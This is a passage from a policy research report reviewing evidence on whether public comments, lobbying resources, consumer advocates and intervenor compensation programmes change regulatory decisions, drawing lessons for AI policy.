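Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. The evidence on Colombia and the NTIA supports a weaker criticism, that neither showed what it had done with the comments. The verdict on Australia seems too harsh, because the government created a body that commenters had asked for. The researchers also object that less than 1 percent of each population responded, but in the United States, 1 percent would be more than three million comments. It matters more whether the people a policy affects, and the groups that represent them, responded.

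### Do comments change rules?

Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly in US sectors with more finished rules than AI. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not, and that business influence grew as the business share of comments rose. The rules drew at most about 55 comments each on average, which suggests that few people outside the affected industries were paying attention. In that respect, they resemble an obscure technical rule on AI more than a public fight over copyright.

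Sending thousands of extra letters doesn't seem to make up for a group's lack of resources. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord grouped commenters into coalitions, checked whether each coalition got what it had asked for, and found little evidence that mass pressure campaigns directly increased a coalition's success. A 2022 study by Balla and colleagues also found that these campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules, and Tran and colleagues cite it as their reason for removing campaign letters. One reason for the weak effect is that ten thousand copies of a letter give an agency no more information than one copy. Campaigns can still change what officials discuss. For example, agencies are more likely to address environmental justice in their published reasoning when many commenters raise it.

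The content of a comment seems to count for more than the political power behind it. Libgober and Rashin, in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded comments on major financial rules by hand and found that the vast majority simply supplied information, while very few threatened to involve politicians. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found that the US financial markets regulator cited members of Congress more often when their comments were higher quality, and that committee chairs got no special treatment. A small group with a friendly legislator might therefore do better to help draft a detailed letter than to collect another signature.

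An agency can cite a comment and still reject it. Love (2026) compared citations with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Fan and Yao report, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change in response to the comment. According to Tran and colleagues, Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court, and that they often cite well-resourced groups whose arguments they then reject. A group that tells its funders how often an agency cited it is therefore reporting that the agency noticed its comments, perhaps only as a legal precaution.

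The other third of citations accompanied a change, which is not a trivial share. But some of those changes would have happened anyway, and the figure excludes comments the agency never cited.

Commenters are also more likely to win small changes than large ones. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Comments about a rule's legal basis received long replies but rarely changed the policy.

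Groups also need resources after the comment period ends, because lobbyists can still meet the White House office that reviews draft rules. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations the office had reviewed. They found that change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but found no such pattern when only public-interest groups did. A charity that spends its whole budget on a written comment may be unable to send anyone to these meetings.

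### How text comparison measures influence

Researchers increasingly use software to compare a proposed rule with the final one. Fan and Yao did this for a sample of EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. Their software split each rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. It then matched comments to the obligations they discussed and checked whether the agency had kept, revised or dropped each obligation.

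Among 12,243 obligations in 29 rulemakings, the EPA revised 69 percent of those that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. This difference does not by itself show that comments work, because controversial rules attract more comments and also undergo more revision, whatever the comments contain. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Most of the obligations that the EPA revised had received no comments.

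The software also handles meaning poorly. If an agency changes "within 30 days" to "within 90 days", almost all the words stay the same, but companies get three times as long to comply. If it rewrites a confusing paragraph, most of the words may change while the duty stays the same. Fan and Yao checked their results by reading obligations themselves and concluded that text similarity could not reliably separate editing from a change in substance. Leahey's work for the Yale Journal on Regulation shows that about 57 percent of obligations in proposed Treasury rules reappear in recognisable form, but a low rate at another agency could likewise reflect either heavier rewriting or a real change of policy.

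Even a perfect comparison of the two texts would miss two kinds of influence that public-interest groups need to know about. A company that persuades officials before they publish the proposal has no reason to ask for changes, so the comparison shows no influence. It also shows none when a consumer group successfully defends a proposed protection against industry attack, because the protection stays in the text unchanged.

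Fan and Yao argue that most of the inequality arises before the agency responds, because only some groups can find and contest the clause that matters. This is plausible, since a proposed rule may run to 200 pages, but their data don't establish it. They had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it, and two versions of their method put organisations' share of comments at 29 percent and 14 percent.

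### What consultation rules can do

Most consultation rules guarantee that people may comment or that officials will consider their comments. Poorly funded groups also need rules that reduce the work of commenting, but these are less common.

#### Minimum periods

Suppose a good comment takes 15 working days, and a group's only policy officer can spare one day a week. The officer would need 15 weeks to write it, while a company that assigns five people full-time could finish in three days. Extending the deadline from 30 to 60 days would let the officer do about eight days' work instead of four, which is still short of the 15 needed.

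A minimum period would still have prevented Colombia's eight-day consultation, and it gives unions and federations time to consult their members. The length of a consultation has little to do with turnout, as the Action Plan request drew over 10,000 responses in 37 days. Agencies may also set a deadline based on the comments they expect, a possibility that *Feasibility and Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper, models mathematically. The UK government made this easier in 2012 when it replaced its standard twelve-week period with a more flexible approach.

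Another weakness of open comment is that exceptions let agencies issue rules without it, which leaves groups no comment period to use. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) studied rules that six US science agencies issued in the first half of 2025 without publishing a proposal first.

#### A duty to give reasons

US courts long treated agencies' obligation to respond to comments as part of the test for whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty instead (Levin, 2025). English courts also require officials to consult while a proposal can still change and to consider the responses conscientiously.

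An agency's duty to respond to comments is the strongest of the rules that let outside groups take part, because courts can enforce it. Love's findings show its limit, since an agency can satisfy the duty by explaining why it disagrees. Enforcing it also takes a lawyer. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organised interests submitting enormous comments, apparently to fill the record with material for later lawsuits. The duty is therefore most useful to groups that can credibly threaten to sue.

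The right to go to court over an unanswered comment covers less of AI policy than one might expect. It did not apply to the AI Action Plan and NTIA consultations, because they were requests for information rather than proposed rules.

A government can voluntarily explain how it used public comments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group the governor convened, describes how the group used more than 60 responses to its draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The summary doesn't attribute individual points, which protects respondents' privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whose suggestions the group adopted.

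#### Publication of responses

Publishing responses saves small groups a little work. They can see what companies want, borrow another charity's analysis and concentrate on the claims that nobody has answered, but only if they can read the responses while they can still reply. The government published the Action Plan responses 40 days after the deadline, which helped researchers more than participants.

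The US Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry into AI allowed a second round of comments replying to the first. This suits a group with one specialist, who can rebut a single mistaken claim without writing a complete response. The specialist still has to find the claim among thousands of pages, which would be easier with a searchable database like the one IFP built for the Action Plan.

Officials face the same volume of comments. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) notes that US agencies are starting to use language models to sort comments, so a model's categories affect what policymakers see. If a model files an unusual objection under a common heading, publishing the original won't ensure that anyone reads it.

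#### Plain-language summaries

Since 2023, US agencies have had to post a plain-language summary of each proposed rule, in no more than 100 words. This helps people decide whether a rule concerns them. A disability charity would still have to work out which of several hundred obligations would affect its members, which is much of the work of responding.

A more useful summary would list the main obligations, who would have to meet them and which points are undecided. The NTIA's 52 sub-questions show why a long document is not necessarily helpful. The case for summaries rests on common sense, because none of these studies measures whether they bring in better comments.

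Language models could do some of this work for any group. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) points out that these models might help citizens understand a proposal and draft a response, but could also widen the gap if experienced participants use them better. A charity might save several days of reading, while a company can use the same tool to produce more comments on more rules.

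#### Active outreach

Outreach shifts some of the work to the government. Officials can telephone the groups affected by a rule, explain the rule and write down what they hear, so a group doesn't have to monitor official websites or produce a legal document. Australia's twelve events drew 549 participants, more than the number of written submissions, although some people may have attended twice.

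The Australian case can't show how much outreach achieves. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have encouraged people to take part. The government also published no list of participants, so outsiders can't check whether the roundtables reached new groups or the usual ones.

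Even with good outreach, a group needs staff time to take part. A charity that sends its only AI specialist to a roundtable loses a day of that person's work, and much more if officials then ask for detailed evidence.

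## Statistical comparisons: whether resources and public funding change decisions

Researchers have compared large numbers of lobbying disputes, electricity-price decisions and interest groups to test whether extra money and staff change what governments decide. None of these comparisons is about AI, but they cover far more decisions than AI policy has yet produced.

### Whether the richer side wins

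The largest study of the question, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), covers 98 issues in US national politics around the turn of the century. To avoid studying only famous issues, the team drew lobbying organisations at random from the federal disclosure lists, giving more weight to those that lobbied most, and asked each which issue it had worked on most recently. An earlier paper from the project, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues' *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), describes more than 300 interviews and 214 "sides". A side is everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, including sympathetic officials, whether or not they work together. The team recorded which sides had won after two years and again after four.

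Businesses in the sample spent about $1 million each on lobbying, and citizens' groups spent less than a fifth of that. Yet the side with more resources was about as likely to lose as to win.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Recent former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
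| Allies at the top of government | 31 | 45% |

Overall, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy at all.

The researchers argue that if money bought influence, the richer side would win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time. But with only 64 issues, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 64 percent, a range that includes the researchers' 60 percent threshold.

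A more detailed analysis in the book does find an advantage for the richer side. The team compared each side's resources with its opponents' and adjusted for the officials on either side. Defenders of existing policy had a 76 percent chance of keeping it for two years if they were relatively poor, and 94 percent if they were relatively rich. For challengers, the same difference in resources raised the chance of winning some change from 17 to 32 percent. After four years, the advantage of being richer was weaker for defenders and gone for challengers.

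The president's position mattered more than money. Defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy for two years fell from 88 to 29 percent when the administration wanted to change it.

### Why money and outcomes can look unrelated

Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills. They paid for the campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations as its public face. The House voted for repeal with only two members against, but the Senate ran out of time. If the tax had been repealed, a poor consumer group would have counted as a winner alongside the phone companies, because every member of a side gets the same result. AI policy has similar partnerships, such as Anthropic's funding of Public First Action.

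When one side brings in more lobbyists, its opponents usually do too, and the team found a large gap in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Challengers had the advantage on twelve of those and won some change on five, which is about the rate for all 98 issues. Defenders had the advantage on the other seven and kept the existing policy on six. Nineteen issues are too few to show what happens in very unequal contests, such as those in AI standards committees.

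The most important explanation is that existing policy already reflects past power. At the time of the study, banks made student loans that the federal government guaranteed, so the banks earned fees at little risk. They were much better organised than students, and they only had to prevent change. A study that follows an issue for four years records whether the banks gained anything more, and misses what they had won before it began. (Congress ended the arrangement in 2010.)

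This argument applies less well to a new field, where the first laws are still being written and early advantages can last for decades. The argument also means that the default matters. The United States has little federal law specific to AI, so a company that opposes regulation there is defending the status quo, while companies that want to loosen the EU's AI Act are challenging it.

Citizens' groups did better than one would expect from their budgets. They made up about 14 percent of the organisations registered to lobby but 26 percent of those that Leech and colleagues identified as major participants. In 16 disputes, business alone faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the coalitions won seven. Business won nine of the eleven disputes in which it and unions were on opposite sides.

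All of this evidence is more than twenty years old. The original researchers revisit the same 98 issues in Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues' *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizens' groups.

### How a US state sets electricity prices

Electricity regulation offers a closer test of public funding because many US states created a public advocate and others did not. The decisions are also numerical, so researchers don't have to judge who won.

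A local electricity network is usually a monopoly, so a state commission controls its prices. When a utility's costs rise, it asks the commission for a rate review and submits its accounts, investment plans and proposed increase. The commission holds hearings, where the utility, the commission's own staff and outside parties present evidence and witnesses. The commissioners then vote on which costs and investments customers must pay for, how much profit to allow, and how to divide the total among households, businesses and factories.

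The allowed return on equity is the profit that the commission builds into prices, as a percentage of the money shareholders have invested. If shareholders have put in $1 billion and the allowed return is 10 percent, the commission sets prices to bring in $100 million of profit a year. The utility may earn more or less, depending on its costs. According to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026), commissions allowed electric utilities an average of 9.84 percent in the first half of 2026.

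A utility's allowed return should be just high enough to attract investors, but experts disagree about how to estimate that. In a 2006 case in Illinois, Commonwealth Edison asked for 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer body that the state legislature created, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for much less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commissioners settled on 10.045 percent. The board didn't get the figure it wanted, but the commission went below its staff's recommendation and commented on the value of the board's approach.

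### What changed when states created advocates

One case can't show what the commissioners would have done without the board, so *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews from 1980 to 2007. By 2007, 33 states had created a consumer advocate. A typical office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and a staff of 10 to 15.

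They estimate that, in states with an advocate, commissions allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower than they otherwise would have. The average utility had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money in 2007, so the difference was worth $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income. Spread over all customers, that was about $6 a year per household.

Households gained more from the way commissions divided the bill between them and businesses. Households normally pay more per unit than businesses do, but the gap was smaller in states with an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues estimated the saving at $42 a year for an average household, or 3.6 percent of its bill. Most of that money came from business customers, not from the utilities' profits.

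The saving on profits from one average utility was several times the advocate's whole budget, and most states have more than one utility. Advocates also spend part of their budgets on other work, so the comparison probably understates what they achieve per dollar on electricity. But it doesn't show that doubling an advocate's budget would double the saving, because the researchers recorded only whether a state had an advocate, not how much the office spent.

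### How the researchers dealt with other differences between states

States with advocates differ from other states in ways that could affect returns. Voters angry about their bills may elect a governor who both creates an advocate and appoints stricter commissioners. In a simple comparison, the commissioners' effect on returns would then look like the advocate's.

Fremeth and colleagues first compared each state before and after it created an advocate, which removes differences between states that don't change over time. They also adjusted for the parties in power, the commissioners' experience, fuel costs, interest rates and other factors.

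Utilities mostly choose when to ask for a review. If they wait until they expect a generous decision, the reviews that take place are not typical. In a given year, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a state with an advocate. The researchers estimated how likely each review was and adjusted the returns to account for this. With the adjustment, they estimated that advocates lowered the return by 0.45 points, compared with 0.33 without it.

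A state's politics could still have changed at the same time as it created its advocate. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes an advocate more likely but affects electricity returns in no other way. They chose state ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints about government agencies and don't take part in rate reviews. The method uses only the differences in whether states have advocates that can be predicted from whether they have ombudsmen. If ombudsmen have no other connection with returns, any link between those differences and returns must come from the advocates.

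With the instrument, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. Fremeth and colleagues take this as a sign that 0.45 may be too low.

### How far to trust the estimate

The instrument has a serious weakness. The researchers chose ombudsmen because a state that has one is probably more sympathetic to consumers, and therefore more likely to fund an advocate. But such a state may also appoint commissioners who allow lower returns. In that case, ombudsmen are associated with lower returns for a reason unrelated to advocates, and the 0.83 figure is too high.

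The study's results suggest that political climate matters. When a state's membership in the Sierra Club, an environmental group, was well above average, its commission allowed returns about 0.37 points lower. That difference is almost as large as the one associated with an advocate, although the club is not mainly concerned with utilities' profits.

The timing also weakens the comparison. Only 17 states created their advocates during the period studied, and 13 of them did so between 1980 and 1984. For most of these states, the data from before the advocate existed cover only a few years, when interest rates and allowed returns were exceptionally high. The researchers adjusted for interest rates but not for each year separately, so their estimate of the advocates' effect could include some of the later nationwide fall in returns.

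The study could instead understate what representation achieves, because some states without an official advocate had someone else representing consumers. Minnesota isn't among the 33, but in 2026 its attorney general and a citizens' utility board both challenged an order that let the utility Xcel raise its prices by about $210 million over two years. News From The States reports that they objected in particular to a higher allowed return.

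Advocates probably do lower returns, since they have the legal tools to do so and several versions of the analysis give the same result. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate that households save $42 is weaker still, because it depends on only three states (Tennessee, California and Wyoming). During California's electricity crisis in 2000 and 2001, the legislature shielded much of households' consumption from price rises, which would have changed how the bill was divided even without an advocate.

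Later publications tend to repeat these numbers. NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators, cites the 0.45 points in its guidance on working with advocates, and the energy research organisation RMI gives the $42 in a policy toolkit, but neither is an independent check. NARUC adds that states designed the advocate's role for the formal proceedings of the 1970s and 1980s, and that regulation has since changed rapidly.

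### Money or legal rights

A state that creates an advocate gives it a budget and also the right to receive everything the utility files with the commission, to take part in hearings and to appeal to the courts. The commissioners must base their decision on the evidence before them, so they can't ignore an advocate's expert without risking defeat in court.

The study can't separate the effect of these rights from that of the money, because the states introduced them together. Both are probably necessary, since an advocate needed money to hire the expert who challenged Commonwealth Edison's figures, and the expert needed the utility's filings to find much to challenge.

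Fremeth and colleagues warn that the result may not apply in Britain, which has created similar consumer bodies but requires much less evidence and reasoning from its regulators. It may not apply to AI either, because a well-funded group can't examine a company's safety tests if it has no right to see them, and officials drafting a bill, unlike utility commissioners, don't have to answer each argument.

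### When a lower return is bad for customers

A lower return saves customers money today, but if it is too low, investors may demand higher interest or refuse to fund new power lines. Daily Energy Insider's *Negative outcomes for rate cases impact utilities' capital costs, says report* describes an analysis of utilities that received the lowest returns. In the year after the decision, the interest investors demanded on these utilities' bonds rose by about 0.12 to 0.19 percentage points compared with utilities that received higher returns.

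Suppose the average utility had $1.75 billion of debt, equal to its shareholders' investment, and eventually paid 0.15 percentage points more interest on all of it. The extra interest would cost $2.6 million a year, about a third of the $7.9 million saving. Customers would still be better off, unless the utility also delayed investment that they needed.

Allowed returns also seem to be too high. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) found that they were significantly higher than several measures of what it costs utilities to raise money. Synapse Energy Economics' *Utility Returns on Equity* cites an estimate from Berkeley's energy institute that excess returns cost US consumers an average of $7 billion a year. If that is right, most commissions could lower returns somewhat without driving investors away, and advocates, who exist in about two-thirds of the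 states, have not closed the gap.

Utilities' control over timing may be one reason. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis confirm that utilities choose strategically when to start a new case. An allowed return stays in force until the next review, so a utility benefits from waiting when interest rates are falling. Advocates can ask the commission for an early review, but they rarely have enough evidence to get one. States with advocates have fewer reviews. Fremeth and colleagues suggest that utilities there control their costs better and need fewer increases, but some may have been keeping an old, generous return at customers' expense.

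### Public funding and invitations in Europe

European governments more often give grants to independent groups than create an official advocate. The best data on these grants come from the Comparative Interest Group Survey, which covers organisations' funding and their contacts with policymakers. Before writing *European union funding of interest groups* (2025), Sanchez Salgado, Hanegraaff and Crepaz used the survey to study access. They analysed more than 2,000 organisations, including business associations and charities, in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovenia and at EU level.

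The surveyed organisations reported how often they had contacted policymakers in the past year and how often policymakers had contacted them. Organisations with and without public funding both initiated contact about eight times a year. But policymakers approached the funded organisations about a third more often, at about six times a year compared with 4.5 for the others.

These figures control for differences in budget, age, professional staff and type of organisation. The pattern held in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands and at EU level, but not in Slovenia, where many groups depend on the state and policymakers seldom approach any of them.

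The researchers suggest that a grant works as a seal of approval. An official filling an advisory committee can assume that a funded group is competent and reasonably cooperative, because another part of government has already checked it. That would explain why funded groups get more invitations but don't lobby more themselves. Groups with larger grants, however, had more of both kinds of access, perhaps because only a large grant pays for staff.

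### Who receives EU money

Invitations that follow grants help balance representation only if the grants reach groups that would otherwise go unheard. *Rebalancing EU Interest Representation?* (Sanchez Salgado, 2014) found that EU money in the social sector was going to groups that speak for excluded people. But *The funding of interest groups in the EU* (Crepaz and Hanegraaff, 2020) disputed the general claim that EU grants reduce bias, and argued that earlier work had paid too little attention to who applies.

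The three researchers' 2025 follow-up, which covers almost 2,500 organisations in eight countries and at EU level, partly supports each view. Rich and experienced groups were more likely to get EU funding, but so were non-governmental organisations (NGOs), especially in policy areas where business dominates. Funding also went more often to groups whose members have a say in internal decisions.

EU funding can therefore narrow the gap between business and NGOs while widening the gap among NGOs. In AI policy, a large consumer federation with a grants department would have a better chance of EU money than a three-person group that specialises in auditing algorithms. The earlier survey analysis suggests that policymakers would also be more likely to invite the federation, since they were most likely to approach groups that had both public funding and plenty of other resources.

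### Why the European results don't settle cause

Officials may invite a group because it has a grant, but they may also give it a grant because they already know and trust it. The survey covers a single year in each place, so it can't show which came first. A respected director or a former minister on the board could also bring in both the grant and the invitation, and the researchers had no measure of such factors.

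Funders may also prefer friendly groups. Some NGO leaders worry that criticism will lose them grants. *Don't bite the hand that feeds you* sets out to test this concern for EU funding. If they are right, funded groups get more invitations partly because they are less critical. Adjusting for organisations' attitudes to government didn't change the access result, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation, but the adjustment relies on groups reporting their own attitudes candidly.

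The survey also didn't distinguish grants for advocacy from grants for running training courses, and only 38 percent of the organisations contacted replied. Most importantly, it measured access rather than influence.

A lottery would provide much better evidence. A public funder with as many applicants per grant as the European AI & Society Fund could draw lots among the applications it judged good enough. Winners and losers would differ only by chance before the grants began, so a later gap in invitations or accepted amendments would be good evidence of the money's effect.

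## Audits and evaluations of programmes that pay for participation

Public funders rarely award advocacy money by lottery, and they usually check their programmes through audits and evaluations. These examine who received the money, what work the recipients did and what officials thought of it. The most detailed cover utility regulation in California and financial regulation in the EU.

### How California pays intervenors

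The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's privately owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, has paid intervenors' costs since 1981. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, count thirteen US states with active programmes of this kind and describe California's as the largest. They wrote the study for the Environmental Defense Fund, which itself claims money from California's programme, and for Gridworks, a nonprofit that works on the electricity grid.

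Suppose a tenants' group wants to challenge an increase in electricity prices. Within 30 days of the first procedural conference, it files a notice of intent that describes its planned work and estimates the cost. It must also show that it represents residential or small business customers.

The group then has to prove "significant financial hardship". An individual does this by disclosing personal finances, but an organisation need only show that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part. In 2010 one group said it expected to spend about $150,000, far more than an average household's utility bill. The test is a legal version of Olson's argument about diffuse interests, and most groups pass it easily.

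During the case, the group submits evidence, questions the utility's witnesses and may negotiate a settlement. It pays its own lawyers and experts, sometimes for years.

After the commission decides the case, the group has 60 days to file its claim. It submits timesheets that divide its hours by issue and cites the passages in the decision that reflect its work. A judge and an analyst check whether the group made a substantial contribution, whether it duplicated other parties' work, and whether its hours and hourly rates are reasonable. The commission then votes on the award. The utility pays the award and recovers the money through its prices. If the case covers a whole industry, the commission instead pays from fees that utilities collect from customers.

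A group can make a substantial contribution without winning. In one case the commission rejected an intervenor's argument but still paid for it, because the argument had added a distinct point of view. The commission also paid groups that had taken part in the proceeding on AT&T's takeover of T-Mobile, which AT&T abandoned in 2011 before the commission had reached a decision. AT&T challenged the awards, and in 2016 a state appeal court ruled that groups can be paid without a final decision, but only for contributions to actual orders or rulings. In 2018 the court criticised the commission again for not tying the payments closely enough to such contributions.

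### What the state auditor found

The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) covers 2008 through 2012, when the commission awarded groups $25.5 million for 337 claims, or about $76,000 per claim. The commission rejected six claims, paid 62 in full and reduced nearly all the others. Overall, groups received 84 percent of what they had asked for.

The auditors closely examined 20 of the 337 awards. Commission staff had cut these by $788,000, or 13 percent, mostly because they considered the hourly rates or the number of hours too high. In one claim, staff allowed four hours instead of 7.6 for reading other parties' documents. The auditors concluded that the commission generally followed the law and that the groups represented a broad range of interests. But they chose the 20 awards by judgment rather than at random, so their findings may not hold for the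 rest.

They also found some poor administration. On one award of $318,000, the commission's accountants added $22,100 in late-payment interest when the commission owed about $560.

Ten groups received 84 percent of the money, and one of them, The Utility Reform Network (TURN), received half. The table shows the share of revenue that five of the ten got from the programme in the latest year available.

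| Group | Awarded, 2008–2012 | Share of its claims paid | Share of its yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Utility Reform Network | $12.7 million | 94% | 89% |
| Utility Consumers' Action Network | $3.0 million | 87% | 24% |
| Disability Rights Advocates | $1.3 million | 83% | 2% |
| Aglet Consumer Alliance | $0.9 million | 90% | 100% |
| The Greenlining Institute | $0.7 million | 49% | 2% |
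| All groups outside the top ten | $4.1 million | 67% | – |

Groups outside the top ten lost a third of what they claimed, while the top ten lost 12 percent. The gap may arise because newer groups do less useful work, or because they do not know how to write a claim the commission will accept. Nine groups, including five of the top ten, asked the commission in 2012 to explain its standards for assessing hours. If even these groups found the standards unclear, a first-time claimant could easily lose money through inexperience.

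### Why claimed savings are not a rate of return

The auditors gave two examples of how much intervenors can help customers. In one, the commission awarded TURN $784,000 and put the benefit to customers at $354 million, or roughly $450 for every dollar paid. In the other, it awarded the Utility Consumers' Action Network $586,000 and put the savings at about $130 million, or roughly $220 for every dollar paid.

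The auditors picked these cases as illustrations, so neither figure is a rate of return on the programme, which would have to include all 337 claims, among them any in which the group changed nothing. The estimates also come from the commission's own award decisions, and the commission has some reason to describe money it has just awarded as well spent.

The size of a saving also depends on what the commission's decision is compared with. Suppose a utility asks for $900 million and the commission allows $570 million after hearing the group, but would have allowed $600 million without it. Customers pay $330 million less than the utility requested, but the group saved them only $30 million. Utilities expect the commission to cut their requests, so they may well ask for more than they hope to get.

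Other parties usually argue for lower prices too. The commission's own Division of Ratepayer Advocates had 137 authorised staff positions and took part in 176 proceedings in 2012. If the division and an intervenor both oppose an item and the commission rejects it, opposition from either one might have been enough.

Michigan's programme has the same problem. An independent board there awards about $2.1 million a year in grants and publishes the estimated savings. Westbrook and colleagues reproduce its figures for grants that closed in 2024. The savings add up to $598 million, but that total counts three rate cases twice because two grants paid for work on each. Without the repeats, the total is $454 million. The grants were worth about $0.8 million, which would imply a return of more than 500 to one. The state's attorney general, who gets about $1.9 million a year from the same fund, also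 represents customers before the commission.

Still, the awards are so small compared with the sums in dispute that a group needs to cause very little of the saving to justify its cost. TURN's $784,000 award was 0.2 percent of the $354 million. The panel study of state consumer advocates, which did estimate what would have happened without them, found savings of several times an advocate's budget. Intervenors may well have achieved something similar, but that is far below the ratio of about 450 to one between the $354 million and TURN's award.

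### Late payment

State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim. It met that deadline for 20 of the 336 claims in the audit period, or 6 percent, and decided 101 of them more than six months late. Officials blamed the judges' workload and said claims tended to arrive in batches. The auditors replied that the commission had never analysed where the delays occurred or asked the legislature for a longer deadline.

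The audit led to some reform. The California Public Utilities Commission completed a study of market pay and has used new ranges of hourly rates since January 2021, according to its *Intervenor Compensation Program*.

Long delays continue, however. The August 2026 edition of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists an undecided claim for $91,725 that the Center for Biological Diversity had filed almost 22 months earlier. The Green Power Institute was still waiting for a decision on $403,164 that it had claimed in December 2024. An earlier edition (2025) lists a joint claim for $509,228 by TURN and the Natural Resources Defense Council that had been pending for more than 17 months. These lists contain only undecided claims, so they don't show how long a typical claim takes to decide.

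The head of one organisation that often takes part told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits about 30 months on average between the opening of a case and payment, so a lawyer it hires today brings in no money for about that long. Some groups borrow at 9 to 10 percent while they wait. The average award in the audit was $76,000. Borrowing that amount at 9.5 percent for 18 months would cost a group about $10,800 in interest, or 14 percent of the award. The commission pays interest on late awards, but at a much lower rate.

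Only California, Idaho and Minnesota still pay solely after the case. Michigan reimburses up to 85 percent of a grant as the group spends it and holds back the rest until the board approves a final report. Massachusetts can pay up to 20 percent in advance in cases of hardship. The drawback of paying earlier is that the state commits money before it knows whether the work is good.

Paying earlier doesn't guarantee that groups will apply. When Maine paid only at the end of a case, nobody applied. It launched a programme with earlier funding in July 2024, and by May 2026 one group had used it.

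Some programmes exist in law but are hardly used. Alaska's regulator has denied all three compensation requests it has received since 1980. Colorado has had a compensation law since 1996, but regulatory officials there told Westbrook and colleagues that its criteria are so strict that nobody has ever received money.

### Repeat players and the cost to customers

Critics object that intervenors slow cases down and that the same few groups collect most of the money. Fixing one of these problems tends to worsen the other. One person interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues welcomed intervenors' perspectives but said that they slow everything down "when the intervenors don't know the process." Groups that know the process are mostly those that have taken part many times. A programme that pays only for expert work will tend to favour them, and one that brings in newcomers will have to accept some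 delay or pay for training.

The audit does include newcomers, such as Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens, which formed to fight a single power line near San Diego. It received $461,000, or 97 percent of its claim, and has never filed another. The commission approved the power line and paid that group and two others a total of more than $2.2 million for their work on the case. If the commission paid only winners, groups would avoid difficult cases and tell the commissioners what they already believed, though some customers may resent paying for arguments that failed.

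Westbrook and colleagues also report the criticism that people facing electricity shutoffs remain unrepresented even where the state pays intervenors. Steady awards to TURN won't change that unless TURN takes up those customers' problems.

The awards directly cost customers $5.1 million a year, or only about 13 cents for each Californian. Customers also pay for the utilities' lawyers and experts, because regulators generally let utilities recover those costs through their prices. If intervenor compensation ended, customers would be paying for only the utilities' side of the argument.

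### California's dispute over insurance intervenors

California also pays intervenors in insurance cases. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval for their rates and lets anyone challenge those rates. Consumer representatives who make a substantial contribution can recover reasonable fees, which the industry funds.

This system is much smaller and even more concentrated. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group in Los Angeles, received $1.43 million in 2025, up from $644,000 in 2024. That was almost 97 percent of the fees awarded in 2025, according to Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026) reported that the group said the 2025 total covered work going back to 2021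 and included 14 rate challenges on which the commissioner had delayed payment. If so, the increase reflects when the department paid rather than how much work the group did.

The commissioner, Ricardo Lara, wanted to change the rules, citing complaints that the process lacks transparency, that a few groups dominate it and that it causes delays and higher costs. The University of San Diego's *The Department of Insurance Continues Rulemaking to Address Intervenor Compensation* (2026) summarises the draft, which would have made groups disclose two years of funding and conflicts of interest when they asked to join a case.

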